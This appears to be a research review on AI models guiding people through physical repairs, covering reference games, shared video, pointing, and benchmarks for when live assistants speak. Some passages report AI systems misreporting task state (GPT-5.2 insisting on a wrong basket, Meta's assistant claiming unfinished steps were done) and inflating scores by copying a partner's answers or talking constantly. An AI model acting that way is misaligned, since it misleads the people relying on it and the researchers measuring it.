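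In one of the dialogues, the target was a deep, rounded basket with a nearly black handle, and in round one the person replied that two baskets fitted the description. They worked out which one was meant, but had to repeat much of that work in round two. In round three, when that basket's turn came, GPT-5.2 described a different one, with a cat's head for a lid. In round four it described a basket that the person had already placed. The person said so, but the model replied that this was the correct basket for the current position, which led to another error.

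In the last two rounds, the person may have found the basket the model described, but the placement still counted as an error because the model was describing the wrong basket. The fall in accuracy therefore combines two problems: the guide loses its place in the sequence, and it keeps changing the names of things. Either can ruin a repair, but they need different remedies, and the researchers did not measure how much each contributed.

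When a person described objects and GPT-5.2 picked them out, the model kept using old wording even as its partner tried to simplify it. One person described a rabbit-shaped basket by its red eyes, and the model asked whether it had little feet. The person adopted "feet" and eventually dropped the eyes. In round four, the model still confirmed its choice as the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet". The choice was correct, but the two never settled on one short name.

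Zeng and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning to keep its replies quick, although their prompt asked it to think briefly before each message. They then ran a few more games between two copies of the model with reasoning on. The table shows the percentage of baskets placed correctly.

| Reasoning setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 18 pairs above) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
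| Low | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Medium | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| High | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |

The steady decline disappeared, which is what matters for a long job, although accuracy still dropped between some rounds at every setting. The researchers see no grounding here, because accuracy didn't rise steadily and the messages stayed long, but a pair that starts at 92% has little room to rise. With at most two runs per setting and each basket worth 8.3 points, the differences between low, medium and high aren't meaningful. The runs suggest that much of the decline in the main experiment came from running the model without reasoning. The researchers didn't repeat the test with a human matcher, and much stronger models than GPT-5.2 were public by December 2026.

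### Where other experiments agree and disagree

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 with low reasoning and ten tangrams, each of which came up five times. The partners took turns as director. The director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure without being able to reply, and both then saw whether the choice was right. The screen marked the figure to describe, so the model did not have to keep track of a sequence.

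| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |

The two copies of GPT-5 clearly learned to understand each other, contrary to what Zeng and colleagues found for AI pairs. Jones and colleagues are in the minority on this point. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of AI models showed no comparable progress. The immediate feedback and the marked figure may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

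The mixed pairs are more relevant to a remote guide. They improved, rather than collapsing as they did with the AI director in the basket task, but were still wrong about 30% of the time at the end. People mostly compared the figures to things, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. Jones and colleagues suspect the two see the figures differently. This difference is probably smaller for a breaker board, whose parts have labels and ordinary names, than for shapes chosen because they have neither.

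Describers usually kept closer to their previous wording for a figure if it had worked than if it had failed. This held for every combination of describer and listener except GPT-5 describing to a person, where success made the model no more likely to keep its wording.

In a second experiment, researchers tried to improve the mixed pairs' performance by prompting GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further over the game. Its messages became as short as people's, and it began to reuse wording more after a success. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs, so short messages alone were not enough.

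Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, asked whether AI partners that use the same words have agreed on them. They recorded games between 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with high reasoning, then made artificial pairs by matching one model's turns with those of a model from a different game, where both were describing the same figure at about the same stage. Shared wording was far more common in real pairs of people than in artificial ones. With the models, nearly every turn contained shared wording in both kinds of pair, so they were using words they would have used with any partner.

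This hardly hurt their scores. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds and used about 59 words per turn, compared with 7 for people. Wang and colleagues report that failures came mostly in later rounds, but this is weak evidence that the models lost track of names. A game ended as soon as the describing model gave away the answer by naming the target's tag. There were 45 failed rounds for 45 pairs, so many of the failures may have been rule violations.

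Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, also found that models could do fairly well without talking as people do. In their game, two players describe their photos to work out which ones they have in common. People scored 16.6 out of 18 on average, GPT-4.1 scored 15.0, GPT-4o-mini 13.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12.6. Guessing would score about 9. Only GPT-4.1 came close to people, and its score was inflated because it often copied its partner's answers, which gained it points when both players happened to have the same correct answers. It used 800 words per game, compared with 338 for people.

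Training can teach models to be briefer. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues trained language models on text-only reference tasks and shortened their messages by up to 26%. Jones and colleagues cite another study, by Vaduguru and colleagues, that rewarded a model for being understood and penalized it for length. The model and its human listeners then came to agree on short names, although only the model could speak.

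Using 59 words per mention is tiring for a follower holding a screwdriver, but a long description that stays the same is safer than a short one that changes. The larger danger in these experiments is that the AI guide will reword a description that had already worked, or move on to the wrong object.

### Keeping a written list

A guide can keep a list of agreed names and read from it. None of these experiments tried this, so its benefit is unproven. GPT-5.2 changed its wording even though it had the full text of the conversation, which suggests that having a record isn't enough. But a list marks one name as the current one, and ordinary software can check each message against it before the follower hears it. For the socket job, the list might look like this:

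| Object | Name to use | Words to avoid | When to check the name again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower breaker marked kitchen | "The bottom kitchen switch" | "The kitchen switch", "the one that's off" | The follower finds another board |
| Screws that hold the faceplate | "The plate screws" | "The screws" | The follower starts on the new socket |
| Screws that clamp the wires | "The wire screws" | "The screws" | The follower starts on the new socket |
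| Wire with brown insulation | "The brown wire" | "The live wire", "the left wire" | There is more than one brown wire |

The follower's own name for an object, such as "the fat grey cable", is often the best choice if it fits only one object, because the follower will recognise it later. If the follower uses a name that isn't on the list, the guide should ask what it refers to: "By the main switch, do you mean the bottom kitchen switch?" After a long break, it helps to give the full description once before going back to the short name.

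The guide also needs a record, kept outside the conversation, of which steps are finished and which comes next. This would address the wrong-order problem in the basket task, which a list of names can't fix. When the person objected that a basket was already in place, the record would have shown that the person was right and which basket to place next.

Instructions also get shorter over a long job. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026), a study of repeated physical assembly, notes that people who work together come to combine several complicated steps into one instruction. By the second socket, a guide may say only "do the same again". This works for the plate screws and wire screws, which are in the same places on every socket of that model. But if the second socket is on a different circuit, the follower would switch off a breaker that doesn't feed it, so the guide should name the breaker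 again for each socket.

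## Using a shared camera view and pointing

A shared camera view lets the guide see which switch the follower has found, rather than relying only on what the follower reports, as on a voice call. How much this helps depends mainly on what the camera shows and how quickly the picture reaches the guide.

### Building a model with and without sight

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), pairs of Stanford students built ten small models out of large Lego blocks. One student, the director, had the finished model and told the other, the builder, how to copy it. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's hands and blocks across the table. In another 14, a low barrier hid them. In ten more pairs, the director taped the instructions, and the builder worked from the tape later, rewinding it as often as needed.

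| What the director could do | Time to build each model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Talk and see the builder's work | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Talk only | 194 seconds | 5% |
| Record the instructions in advance | 245 seconds, plus the time to record them | 39% |

Pairs finished in half the time when the director could see the work, but this made little difference to accuracy, because pairs who could only talk compensated by talking more, using 450 words per model rather than 213. In the one model that the researchers timed block by block, pairs spent 21% of the time checking whether a block was in the right place when the director couldn't see the work, and 5% when the director could. A guide on the phone can therefore be about as accurate as one who can see, at least on a simple task, but needs more time.

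Directors who recorded their instructions got no response from the builder, so they had no way of finding out which descriptions didn't work. One builder using a tape got all ten models wrong. The researchers gave the same tape to someone else, who got nine wrong, so the fault was probably in the instructions.

A second, higher barrier hid the partners' faces from each other for half of the models. This made no measurable difference to any result, which suggests that a follower with one camera should point it at the breaker board rather than their own face.

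### How actions replace words

Most of the time saved came from builders responding with actions instead of words. In one exchange, the director said "Take a short blue," and the builder picked up a block. The director saw it and immediately said where to put it. The director still made an identification request and then gave a separate instruction, as in Cohen's telephone calls, but the builder didn't have to say anything.

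Clark and Krych went through 16 video clips of such exchanges frame by frame and counted 332 actions by builders. In 40% of them, the builder held a block just above where it seemed to belong, which the researchers call poising. In another 21%, the builder held up a block for the director to inspect. Both worked as questions ("Here?" or "This one?"), and the director could answer before the block was in place.

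These questions often came in the middle of the instruction. On average, builders began moving a block into position about 0.6 seconds before the director finished describing where it went. One director had said "put it on the right hand half of the" when the builder held the block over the correct spot. She broke off to say "yes" and then finished the sentence. Directors interrupted themselves at least 44 times in the 16 clips, and usually didn't finish what they had been saying. In another clip, a builder tried four positions in about four seconds, and the director rejected the first three and accepted the last.

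A follower who holds a finger over the upper kitchen switch is also asking whether it is the right one, and a guide who sees this can say "no, the row below" before the follower changes anything. But flipping a switch takes much less time than attaching a block, so the guide should ask the follower to hold a finger over the switch and wait for an answer.

Sight also lets the guide notice things that the follower doesn't mean to communicate. Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003), in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, recorded people repairing a bicycle with a helper. One person fitting a saddle said that the bolt still needed tightening. The helper, standing beside the bicycle, replied, "You're loosening it right now." Over the phone, the helper would have concluded from the same remark that all was well.

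A shared camera view can also show the helper that the worker doesn't know a word. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* gives the example of a worker who hears "kitty-corner", meaning diagonally opposite, and puts the piece directly above the other one. A helper who sees this can rephrase the instruction at once.

People adjust what they say according to what they think their partner can see. In the puzzle experiment in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, workers confirmed their own progress much more often when the helper couldn't see it, although the workers' view was the same throughout. When the helper had a live view, the two confirmed progress about equally often. Adjusting in this way saves effort as long as the helper can see the work. If the follower at the breaker board believes that the camera shows everything, they may stop reading out labels, and a guide with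 a poor view then has less information than a guide on a voice call.

### Why video did not speed up bicycle repairs

The Lego directors sat at the same table as the builders and watched the work directly. Kraut and colleagues tested what happens when a remote helper sees the work through a camera. The worker wore a camera above the left eye and, in front of the right eye, a small display that showed the camera picture, the helper's face and a repair manual.

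In the first experiment, 60 students attempted three repairs, either alone or with a remote expert. Those with an expert averaged 7.5 minutes per repair, against 16.5 minutes for those working alone, and did better work. But when the expert could also see the camera picture, the repairs were no faster or better than with voice alone.

With video, workers described less of what they were doing, and experts offered more help without being asked. In the second experiment, each of 25 workers did one repair with the helper beside them, one by video and one by voice.

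| Where the helper was | Average time per repair | Utterances per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the worker | 9 minutes | 80 |
| Elsewhere, with video and voice | 13 minutes | 138 |
| Elsewhere, with voice only | 13 minutes | 123 |

The difference in utterances between video and voice could be due to chance, but video clearly didn't reduce the amount of talk. This was partly because pairs spent time working out what the helper could see. The camera pointed wherever the worker's head pointed, so parts on the table or on the far side of the bicycle were often out of the picture. Workers asked things like "Can you see the table?" One said "Look at this," and the helper replied, "Look at what?" Pairs working side by side or by voice alone rarely needed to talk about this.

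Small parts were difficult even when the camera pointed at them. One helper on video had to ask whether the worker was loosening or tightening a part. The worker answered, "Tightening," and the helper had to accept this, although another worker had been wrong about the same thing.

The equipment explains some of these results. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* mentions that the camera slipped on workers' heads and that the video transmission had problems. It also cites a 2003 study by Fussell, Setlock and Kraut in which pairs did better with a video view of the work than with voice alone. The remote partners in that study could make gestures that appeared in the video image, which the bicycle helpers couldn't do.

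The same 2003 study found that a fixed, wide-angle camera led to better guidance than a head-mounted one. Today's cameras are much sharper, but a camera in smart glasses still points wherever the wearer's head does. For a breaker board, a phone propped up with the whole board in view may be more useful, and it leaves both of the follower's hands free.

### What delay, angle and framing cost

Video can fail in several ways at once during a bicycle repair, so it is hard to tell which problem caused the trouble. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, separated these problems by using a puzzle on two computer screens. The helper saw the finished puzzle of four square pieces and told the worker which pieces to choose from a set of eight and where to put them. The two could always hear each other without delay. The researchers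 changed only the helper's view of the worker's puzzle.

| What the researchers changed | The helper's view | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (12 pairs) | Live | 51 seconds |
| | Three seconds late | 69 seconds |
| | None | 75 seconds |
| Angle (32 pairs) | Same as the worker's | 37 seconds |
| | Flipped and rotated | 86 seconds |
| Updating (same 32 pairs) | Live | 50 seconds |
| | Snapshots sent by the worker | 73 seconds |
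| Framing (24 pairs) | The whole work area | 55 seconds |
| | An area the size of four pieces | 59 seconds |
| | An area the size of one piece | 68 seconds |
| | None | 92 seconds |

A live view helped most when the pieces were hard to describe. Without any view, pairs given tartan pieces took much longer than pairs given plain coloured ones, but with a live view the difference almost disappeared. The earlier puzzle experiment also found a larger benefit when the pieces kept changing colour, which soon made a name like "the red one" out of date. A guide will therefore gain more from video when the follower is sorting through a bundle of grey cables than when the follower is choosing between clearly labelled switches.

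#### Delay

A shared view delayed by three seconds was barely better than none, and the difference could be due to chance. In *The impact of delayed visual feedback on collaborative performance* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2006), the same researchers varied the delay from 0.06 to 3.3 seconds and found that communication broke down once it exceeded about 0.95 seconds.

An example from the Lego study shows why timing matters. A builder held his block over one spot and then moved it towards another. A tenth of a second before he reached the second spot, the director said, "Yeah, that end." The builder worked out from the timing that the director meant the first spot, so he went back and correctly attached the block there. If the director had answered half a second later, the builder would probably have attached it in the wrong place.

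On a video call, delays can make an AI guide's "yes" arrive too late. If the picture takes 0.4 seconds to reach the guide, the guide takes 0.6 seconds to respond, and its voice takes 0.2 seconds to reach the follower, the "yes" arrives 1.2 seconds after the moment it refers to. The builder who tried four positions in four seconds would already have been on the next one. An assistant that examines only one video frame per second can add as much as another second of delay.

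At the breaker board, the guide shouldn't answer just "yes" or "that one", because the follower's finger may have moved by the time the answer arrives. "Yes, the bottom kitchen switch" is still correct if it arrives late. The guide also can't rely on shouting "stop", because a follower can flip a switch in well under 1.2 seconds. The follower needs to know in advance to keep still until the guide has answered.

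#### Angle

The angle of view made the largest difference in the table. In the rotated condition, the software flipped the helper's picture and turned it by 45, 90 or 135 degrees, and puzzles took more than twice as long. Helpers could still see whether the puzzle was right, because the software turned the picture of the finished puzzle in the same way. But they could no longer rely on directions like "to the left of the black one", because their left no longer matched the worker's.

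Some pairs coped by having the helper steer the worker's movements. One helper told the worker to move a piece around and then repeated "keep going" seven times until it was in the right place. This depends on a live view. Snapshots were only slightly slower than live video when the views matched, but the difference was much larger when the picture was rotated. Workers also sent more snapshots when the views didn't match, about 12 per puzzle instead of five.

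These results suggest that still photos are good enough when the guide sees the object the same way up as the follower and can describe it easily. The breaker board usually meets both conditions, but a phone held sideways may send a picture in which the two rows look like two columns. A guide who hasn't noticed the rotation then can't tell which breakers "the lower row" refers to. The printed labels show which way up the board is.

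#### Framing

Even a view the size of a single piece reduced the average time from 92 to 68 seconds, because the helper could see whether the worker had chosen the right piece. Larger views helped further, probably because the helper could also keep track of the whole puzzle. With a small view, pairs used more remarks such as "got it" and "done" to report their progress. One helper asked, "Can you pan across please?" before agreeing that the puzzle was finished.

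Helpers in this experiment knew they were looking at part of a larger area and had a picture of the finished puzzle. A guide looking at someone's breaker board may have neither advantage.

### When only the upper row is in shot

Suppose the follower holds the phone close to the board so that the labels are readable, and the picture shows only the upper row. The guide sees four switches, one marked "kitchen". The guide says, "Put your finger on the kitchen switch," and a finger appears on it. The picture is consistent with the guide's belief that there is only one kitchen switch, but it would look the same if there were another just below the frame. The guide may be more confident than one who heard only "okay", because it has seen the follower touch the upper switch.

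The follower is unlikely to correct this. They can see the whole board, and because the guide can clearly see something, they may assume it sees the whole board too. If they don't know where the camera's view ends, they have little reason to ask which switch the guide means.

Kraut and colleagues recommend making it clear to both sides what they can both see. A guide can say, "I can see one row of four switches. Is there anything above or below it?" Showing followers their own camera picture also helps, if they look at it. The guide can be sure it has seen every switch only when the picture shows all the edges of the board, or when the follower has counted the switches.

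A single picture may not show the whole board with readable labels. If a video frame 1,280 pixels wide covers 40 centimetres of wall, each millimetre gets about three pixels, so a three-millimetre letter is only about ten pixels high. Handwriting that small can be hard to read, especially if the picture is blurred. If the follower moves closer so that the frame covers ten centimetres, the same letter is nearly 40 pixels high, but most of the board is out of shot. The guide therefore needs a wide picture to count the switches, then close pictures to read their labels.

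The follower's hand can also hide the switch, and the finger pointing to it may cover its label. In *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, a survey of research on video from body-worn cameras, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) note that hands and the objects they hold persistently cover the most informative part of the picture.

A flat picture also shows depth poorly. If a fingertip is a distance *d* in front of the board and the camera looks from an angle *θ* to one side, the finger appears to be over a point *d* × tan *θ* from the true one. With the finger three centimetres from the board and the camera 30 degrees to the side, the error is about 1.7 centimetres. This is roughly the width of a standard breaker, so the finger can appear to be over the neighbouring switch. If the fingertip touches the board, *d* and the error are both close to zero.

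| What is wrong with the view | What the guide may wrongly believe | What the guide can say |
|---|---|---|
| The lower row is out of shot | There is only one kitchen switch | "Step back until I can see every edge of the board." |
| A hand covers the label | The finger is on the switch it was moving towards | "Keep your finger there and read me the label." |
| The camera is off to one side | The finger is on the switch next door | "Rest your fingertip on the board, just below the switch." |
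| The picture is late | The finger is still where it appears to be | "Stay there until I answer." |
| The phone is on its side | The rows are columns | "Which row is nearer the floor?" |

### How the guide can point

Helpers in the bicycle study could see the part they meant but couldn't point at it. One said, "If I could point to it, it's right there." Workers could see the helper's hands in a small video window, but a hand's position in that window didn't correspond to any place on the bicycle. Workers on video often used words like "this" and "these" for parts they were showing to the camera, while helpers almost never used such words.

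Kraut and colleagues describe several ways to let the guide point. Hideaki Kuzuoka and others built remote-controlled laser pointers, which put a spot of light on the object itself. Other systems overlay images of the guide's gestures on the view of the work. Similarly, an AI guide that can draw on the follower's phone or glasses display can outline the switch in the camera picture.

These methods differ in where the mark appears. A laser spot is on the real board, so the follower can see it without looking at a screen, and it stays on the same switch when the phone moves. An outline appears only on the screen, so the follower has to match what it marks to the real object. This is easy for a clearly labeled switch and harder for one cable in a bundle. Glasses that place the outline over the wearer's view avoid this step if they position it correctly.

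Outlines on live video can also lag behind the picture. If the phone moves sideways at five centimetres per second and the outline is half a second late, the outline is off by 2.5 centimetres, which is more than the width of a breaker. To avoid this, the guide can freeze the picture, mark the switch on the still photo and ask the follower to compare the photo with the board.

The guide also needs to know that the follower can see the mark. Saying "the one I've outlined" doesn't help if the outline didn't appear or the follower isn't looking at the screen, just as the red box didn't help Wright and Suhr's listeners, who couldn't see it. Asking "Can you read me the label on the outlined switch?" checks both that the follower can see the outline and that it is on the right switch.

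If the guide describes the object as well as marking it, the follower can notice a mistake. When the guide says "the bottom kitchen switch" but the outline is on the upper one, the follower can see that something is wrong, which they couldn't do if the guide had only said "this one."

A pointer makes it clearer which object the guide means, but the guide may still have chosen the wrong one. For example, a guide that can see only the upper row of switches may accurately outline the upper kitchen switch when the follower needs the lower one. The follower will find the outlined switch at once and have less reason to question it than if the guide had said "the kitchen switch", because the outline marks only one switch. The guide should therefore look at the whole board before pointing at any part of it. If two switches still seem possible, the guide can outline both and ask how they differ.

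### How the follower can point

Pointing seems easier for the follower, who can touch the switch and ask, "Is it this one?" A person watching can usually answer straight away. An AI guide has to find the fingertip in the picture, work out which object it indicates, and match the word "this" to the right moment in the video. It also has to recognise whether the hand is pointing at all, since a hand near a switch may be about to flip it or just resting on the board. Clark and Krych distinguish signals, which people produce to communicate, from symptoms, which merely reveal what they are doing. A guide can learn from both, but it only needs to answer signals.

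Zamani and Ziaeetabar, whose survey covers research up to July 2026, conclude that vision-language models are more reliable at identifying visible objects than at interpreting actions or the user's intent. They report that changing one verb or noun in a description was enough to change the answers of even large models built for egocentric video. Such models may confuse "take" with "put", which look alike except for a brief moment of contact. Switching a breaker on and switching it off also look alike, so a guide should judge by the switch's final position rather than the hand's movement.

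The survey also notes that the object in use is often small, the camera moves with the wearer's head, and objects leave the picture and come back, all of which affect pointing. In one set of results it cites, stabilising the video around the hands improved a model's recognition of the steps in a task by 17%. These findings concern recognising actions and tracking objects, so they show where pointing could go wrong but not how often an assistant will misinterpret a pointing gesture. Stronger models have also appeared since many of the surveyed studies.

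The follower can make pointing easier to interpret by touching the board, holding still for a couple of seconds and reading the label aloud. Holding still matters most if the assistant examines only a few frames per second. A follower who says "not this one, this one" while moving a finger from the upper switch to the lower one has pointed at two objects in about a second, and the assistant must match each "this" to the right frame. Circling the switch in a photo avoids this problem because the circle doesn't move.

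The assistant's reply should identify the switch by details such as its position or label, rather than by the finger touching it. "You're touching the upper one, with 'lights' next to it" gives the follower something to check. If the assistant says only "Yes, that's the one," it may have identified the wrong switch, or it may have ignored the hand and assumed that the follower was right.

Users can test whether an assistant follows their pointing before relying on it for a job. The user puts two similar objects, such as mugs, on a table, tells the assistant which one they want, then touches each in turn and asks, "Is it this one?" An assistant that answers yes both times isn't using the finger to decide. The test is worth repeating with the mugs close together, with one at the edge of the picture and with the camera off to one side, because the picture helps least in these conditions. Finally,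 the user can move one mug out of shot and ask which mug the assistant thinks they mean. A careful assistant will mention that it can see only one.

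## How well AI guides watch live video and correct mistakes

A guide with a live picture can notice a mistake without being asked. A person with a finger on the wrong switch believes it is the right one and has no reason to ask. For this reason, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* that an assistant has to offer help unprompted. They add that detecting an error five seconds late has little practical value. Most AI models don't offer unprompted help. Yao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* that even video-call apps that seem interactive answer only when addressed.

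### How a live guide works

A live guide repeatedly takes pictures from the camera, compares them with a record of the task, and decides whether to speak. It keeps watching while it speaks in case the follower has moved on.

The system in *Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), built at Meta, takes two pictures per second. If a follower flips a breaker in 0.2 seconds, the movement falls between two pictures about 60% of the time, and the guide has to infer what happened from the switch's position before and after. The model also can't review the entire video every half second, so it receives only the latest eight seconds and up to 14 earlier eight-second clips from moments when the plan changed, for a total of two minutes at most. A wide view of the breaker board from early in the job may not be in any of those clips, so the guide should write down that there are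 two kitchen switches as soon as it sees them.

The record of the task is a written plan that marks each step as completed, current or next. It also describes what the camera should show during the current step and once that step is finished. For example, if the step is to unscrew the leg of a nightstand, the guide should stay quiet while the camera shows a wrench turning the screw.

One model, the watcher, decides at every sample whether to speak. A second model, the planner, revises the plan only after the watcher has spoken. This saves computing because a guide should be silent most of the time. But if the watcher misses a mistake, the guide keeps using a plan that doesn't account for it.

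*ProcAgent* (2026) describes a similar system, which silently records a step when the picture matches the plan for a successful step. This reduces chatter, but it can hide a wrong identification. Suppose two switches are marked "kitchen" and the lower one is meant. If the plan only reads "switch off the breaker marked kitchen", flipping the upper switch matches it, so the guide marks the step as done and the follower may take its silence as approval. The plan needs to include the detail that distinguishes the two switches, such as "the lever in the lower row is down".

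The last part of the cycle is cancelling speech that is out of date. FLUID-Agent, built at the University of Michigan (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *FLUID*), keeps watching while it talks, stops talking when the user asks something, and drops remarks that no longer apply. This prevents a late "yes" from reaching the follower when their finger is already on another switch.

A guide can also identify every object correctly and still be wrong about the state of the task. At Meta's Connect event in September 2025, a cook wearing the company's smart glasses asked the live assistant how to start a steak sauce. The assistant told him that he had already combined the base ingredients, which he hadn't, and that he should now grate a pear. He asked again and got the same answer. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later said that the cook's spoken command had started the assistant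 on all the glasses in the building, which overloaded the server. An overload would more easily explain a slow or missing reply than a false statement about what was in the bowl.

### Recordings of people guiding people

Researchers can test a live guide on recordings in which one person watched another's camera view and gave spoken help. In HoloAssist, a person wearing an augmented-reality headset handles objects while a remote instructor talks them through the job. Aggarwal, Bahirwani and Colaco (2026) note in *From Videos to Conversations* that HoloAssist also records gaze and hand positions and labels the mistakes. WTaG, short for "Watch, Talk and Guide", covers kitchen tasks such as making coffee, and its users had seen the recipe beforehand. Ego-EXTRA contains recordings of experts assisting trainees. *DIVE*, a test published in October 2026, uses Ego-EXTRA among other sources and marks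 when each mistake first becomes visible.

Zhao and colleagues labelled what the instructors said and what prompted it in 43 sessions from WTaG and 72 from HoloAssist. They counted a remark as necessary if the user would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information, and as optional if the user would have managed without it.

| | WTaG | HoloAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of video | 7.6 | 6.3 |
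| Median length of a session | 9.9 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Instructor's turns per minute | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Necessary remarks that no user utterance had prompted | 34% | 69% |
| Completed steps followed by a necessary remark | 13% | 66% |
| Completed steps followed by an optional remark | 18% | 12% |
| Completed steps followed by no remark | 70% | 22% |

These instructors didn't follow a fixed rule such as "announce the next step when the last one is done". That rule would suit most of the HoloAssist sessions but would irritate the WTaG users, who already knew the recipe. A guide helping someone at a breaker board has to judge whether the person already knows the steps.

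Recordings like these are scarce and expensive, so many developers train their systems on invented conversations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this for their system, ProAssist, in *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos*. Aggarwal and colleagues used a language model to turn videos of people working alone into 507 conversations between an expert and a novice, and two annotators judged 93% of a sample of turns usable. But the people in these videos never heard the expert, so none of the mistakes they make come from hearing a description that fits two objects and picking the wrong one. Training on the videos therefore doesn't cover that kind of mistake.

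### Scoring when a guide speaks

Earlier tests usually compared an AI guide's remarks with the human instructor's and accepted those that came within a fixed time of the original. Zhao and colleagues replaced this with a window for each necessary remark. For unprompted remarks, the window opens at the first sign of trouble and closes when the remark would no longer help. Between these is the moment when there is enough evidence that the remark is needed, and speaking at that moment earns the full score of 1. If the guide speaks earlier, the score is

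1 − 0.7 × (time still to go until the evidence is sufficient / time from first sign to sufficient evidence)²

If the guide speaks later, the score is

√cos(90° × time since the evidence was sufficient / time from sufficient evidence to the end of the window)

Suppose a follower reaches for the upper kitchen switch ten seconds into a clip, touches it at 12 seconds and flips it at 14.

| When the guide starts to speak | What the follower is doing | Score |
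|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Starting to reach for the upper row | 0.30 |
| 11 seconds | Moving closer to the switch | 0.83 |
| 12 seconds | Touching the switch | 1.00 |
| 13 seconds | Still touching it | 0.84 |
| 13.5 seconds | About to flip it | 0.62 |
| 14 seconds | Flipping it | 0 |

The penalty is small for short delays and large for long ones. To check whether people agree, three researchers rated how suitable six different moments would have been for each of 79 remarks from WTaG. The new windows matched their ratings better than a fixed window did. The researchers also used these ratings to choose the exact shape of the penalty curve, so they aren't an independent test of it.

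The best moment for questions and other remarks prompted by the user is as soon as the user stops speaking. The overall measure, timely correctness, is the average score across all necessary remarks. A guide scores zero for a remark if it says nothing, speaks outside the window, or says something that another language model judges to differ in content from what the instructor said.

### Five systems and the human instructors

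The comparison is much more up to date than most studies in this field because it included Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google released in September 2026. The other systems were FLUID-Agent, which runs on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B; JoyAI-VL-Interaction, from the Chinese retailer JD.com; and two smaller, older systems. All five received live video and sound and replied aloud. The table shows timely correctness for unprompted guidance, on a scale where 1 is the best score.

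| Guide | WTaG | HoloAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Human instructors | 0.921 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| FLUID-Agent | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| ProAssist | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| VideoLLM-online | 0.015 | 0.018 |

A score of 0.063 is equivalent to making one correct, perfectly timed remark for every 16 needed. Gemini's lead on WTaG is within the margin of error. The systems did better when the user had asked something. For those remarks, FLUID-Agent scored 0.209 on WTaG and Gemini scored 0.126. All the systems did badly when the user had made an error or was stuck, and when the guide needed to ask a question.

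Slow replies explain little of this. FLUID-Agent typically took 1.15 seconds to answer a user, and a guide that reacted that quickly to the finger on the upper switch would score 0.79 in the example above.

The systems do perform worse than people, but the scoring method partly explains the high human score. The list of necessary remarks came from what the instructors had said, so the instructors could lose points for timing but hardly for content. Their score of 0.921 shows that they spoke soon after a need became clear, but not that they caught 92% of the mistakes, because a mistake that the instructor missed isn't on the list. A system that noticed such a mistake would get no credit and would lose points on another measure, the share of its remarks that were appropriate. On that measure, every system scored below 0.17, while people scored above 0.83.

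The recordings also limit what the test can show. Each system received the real conversation up to that point, including the instructor's words, instead of its own earlier remarks. This prevents one error from affecting later responses, but in a real job errors do carry over. The person in the video also can't react to the AI guide. If a system said "the small spoon" when there were two, nobody would pick up the wrong one, so the test can't count misidentifications that the guide causes.

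A guide can raise its score on timely help by talking constantly. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of FLUID-Agent in which a language model decided directly whether to speak, without first setting out the evidence for doing so. Its score for unprompted guidance rose from 0.046 to 0.119 on WTaG and from 0.062 to 0.171 on HoloAssist. But on WTaG it made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute, only 2% of them appropriate, and it talked during three-quarters of the user's speaking time. A follower would soon stop listening to it. In *GuideMe*, a July 2026 test, VideoLLM-online almost never stayed silent, while two other models trained on live video, Dispider and MMDuet2, hardly spoke.

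### Knowing when to speak and knowing what is wrong

A guide may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't realise it should speak, hasn't seen what went wrong, or can't turn what it saw into useful advice. Zhao and colleagues separated these causes with an "evidence ladder", in which they gave a system more help at each level but never told it what to say. At the first level above normal running, they made the system speak exactly when a remark was needed and kept it silent otherwise. At the next, they also told it the type of reason for speaking, such as an error. At the top level, they told it the specific facts. For the breaker board, the three levels would be "speak now", "speak now, there has been an error" and "speak now, there has been an error, and the finger is on the upper kitchen switch".

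| Help given, WTaG sessions | Gemini 3.8 Live | JoyAI-VL-Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| When to speak | 0.259 | 0.127 |
| When to speak and the type of reason | 0.273 | 0.119 |
| When to speak, the type of reason and the facts | 0.354 | 0.178 |

These scores are also for unprompted guidance. Telling Gemini when to speak quadrupled its score, and Zhao and colleagues call deciding when to speak a major bottleneck. Telling it the type of reason for speaking made almost no difference, while giving it the facts helped somewhat.

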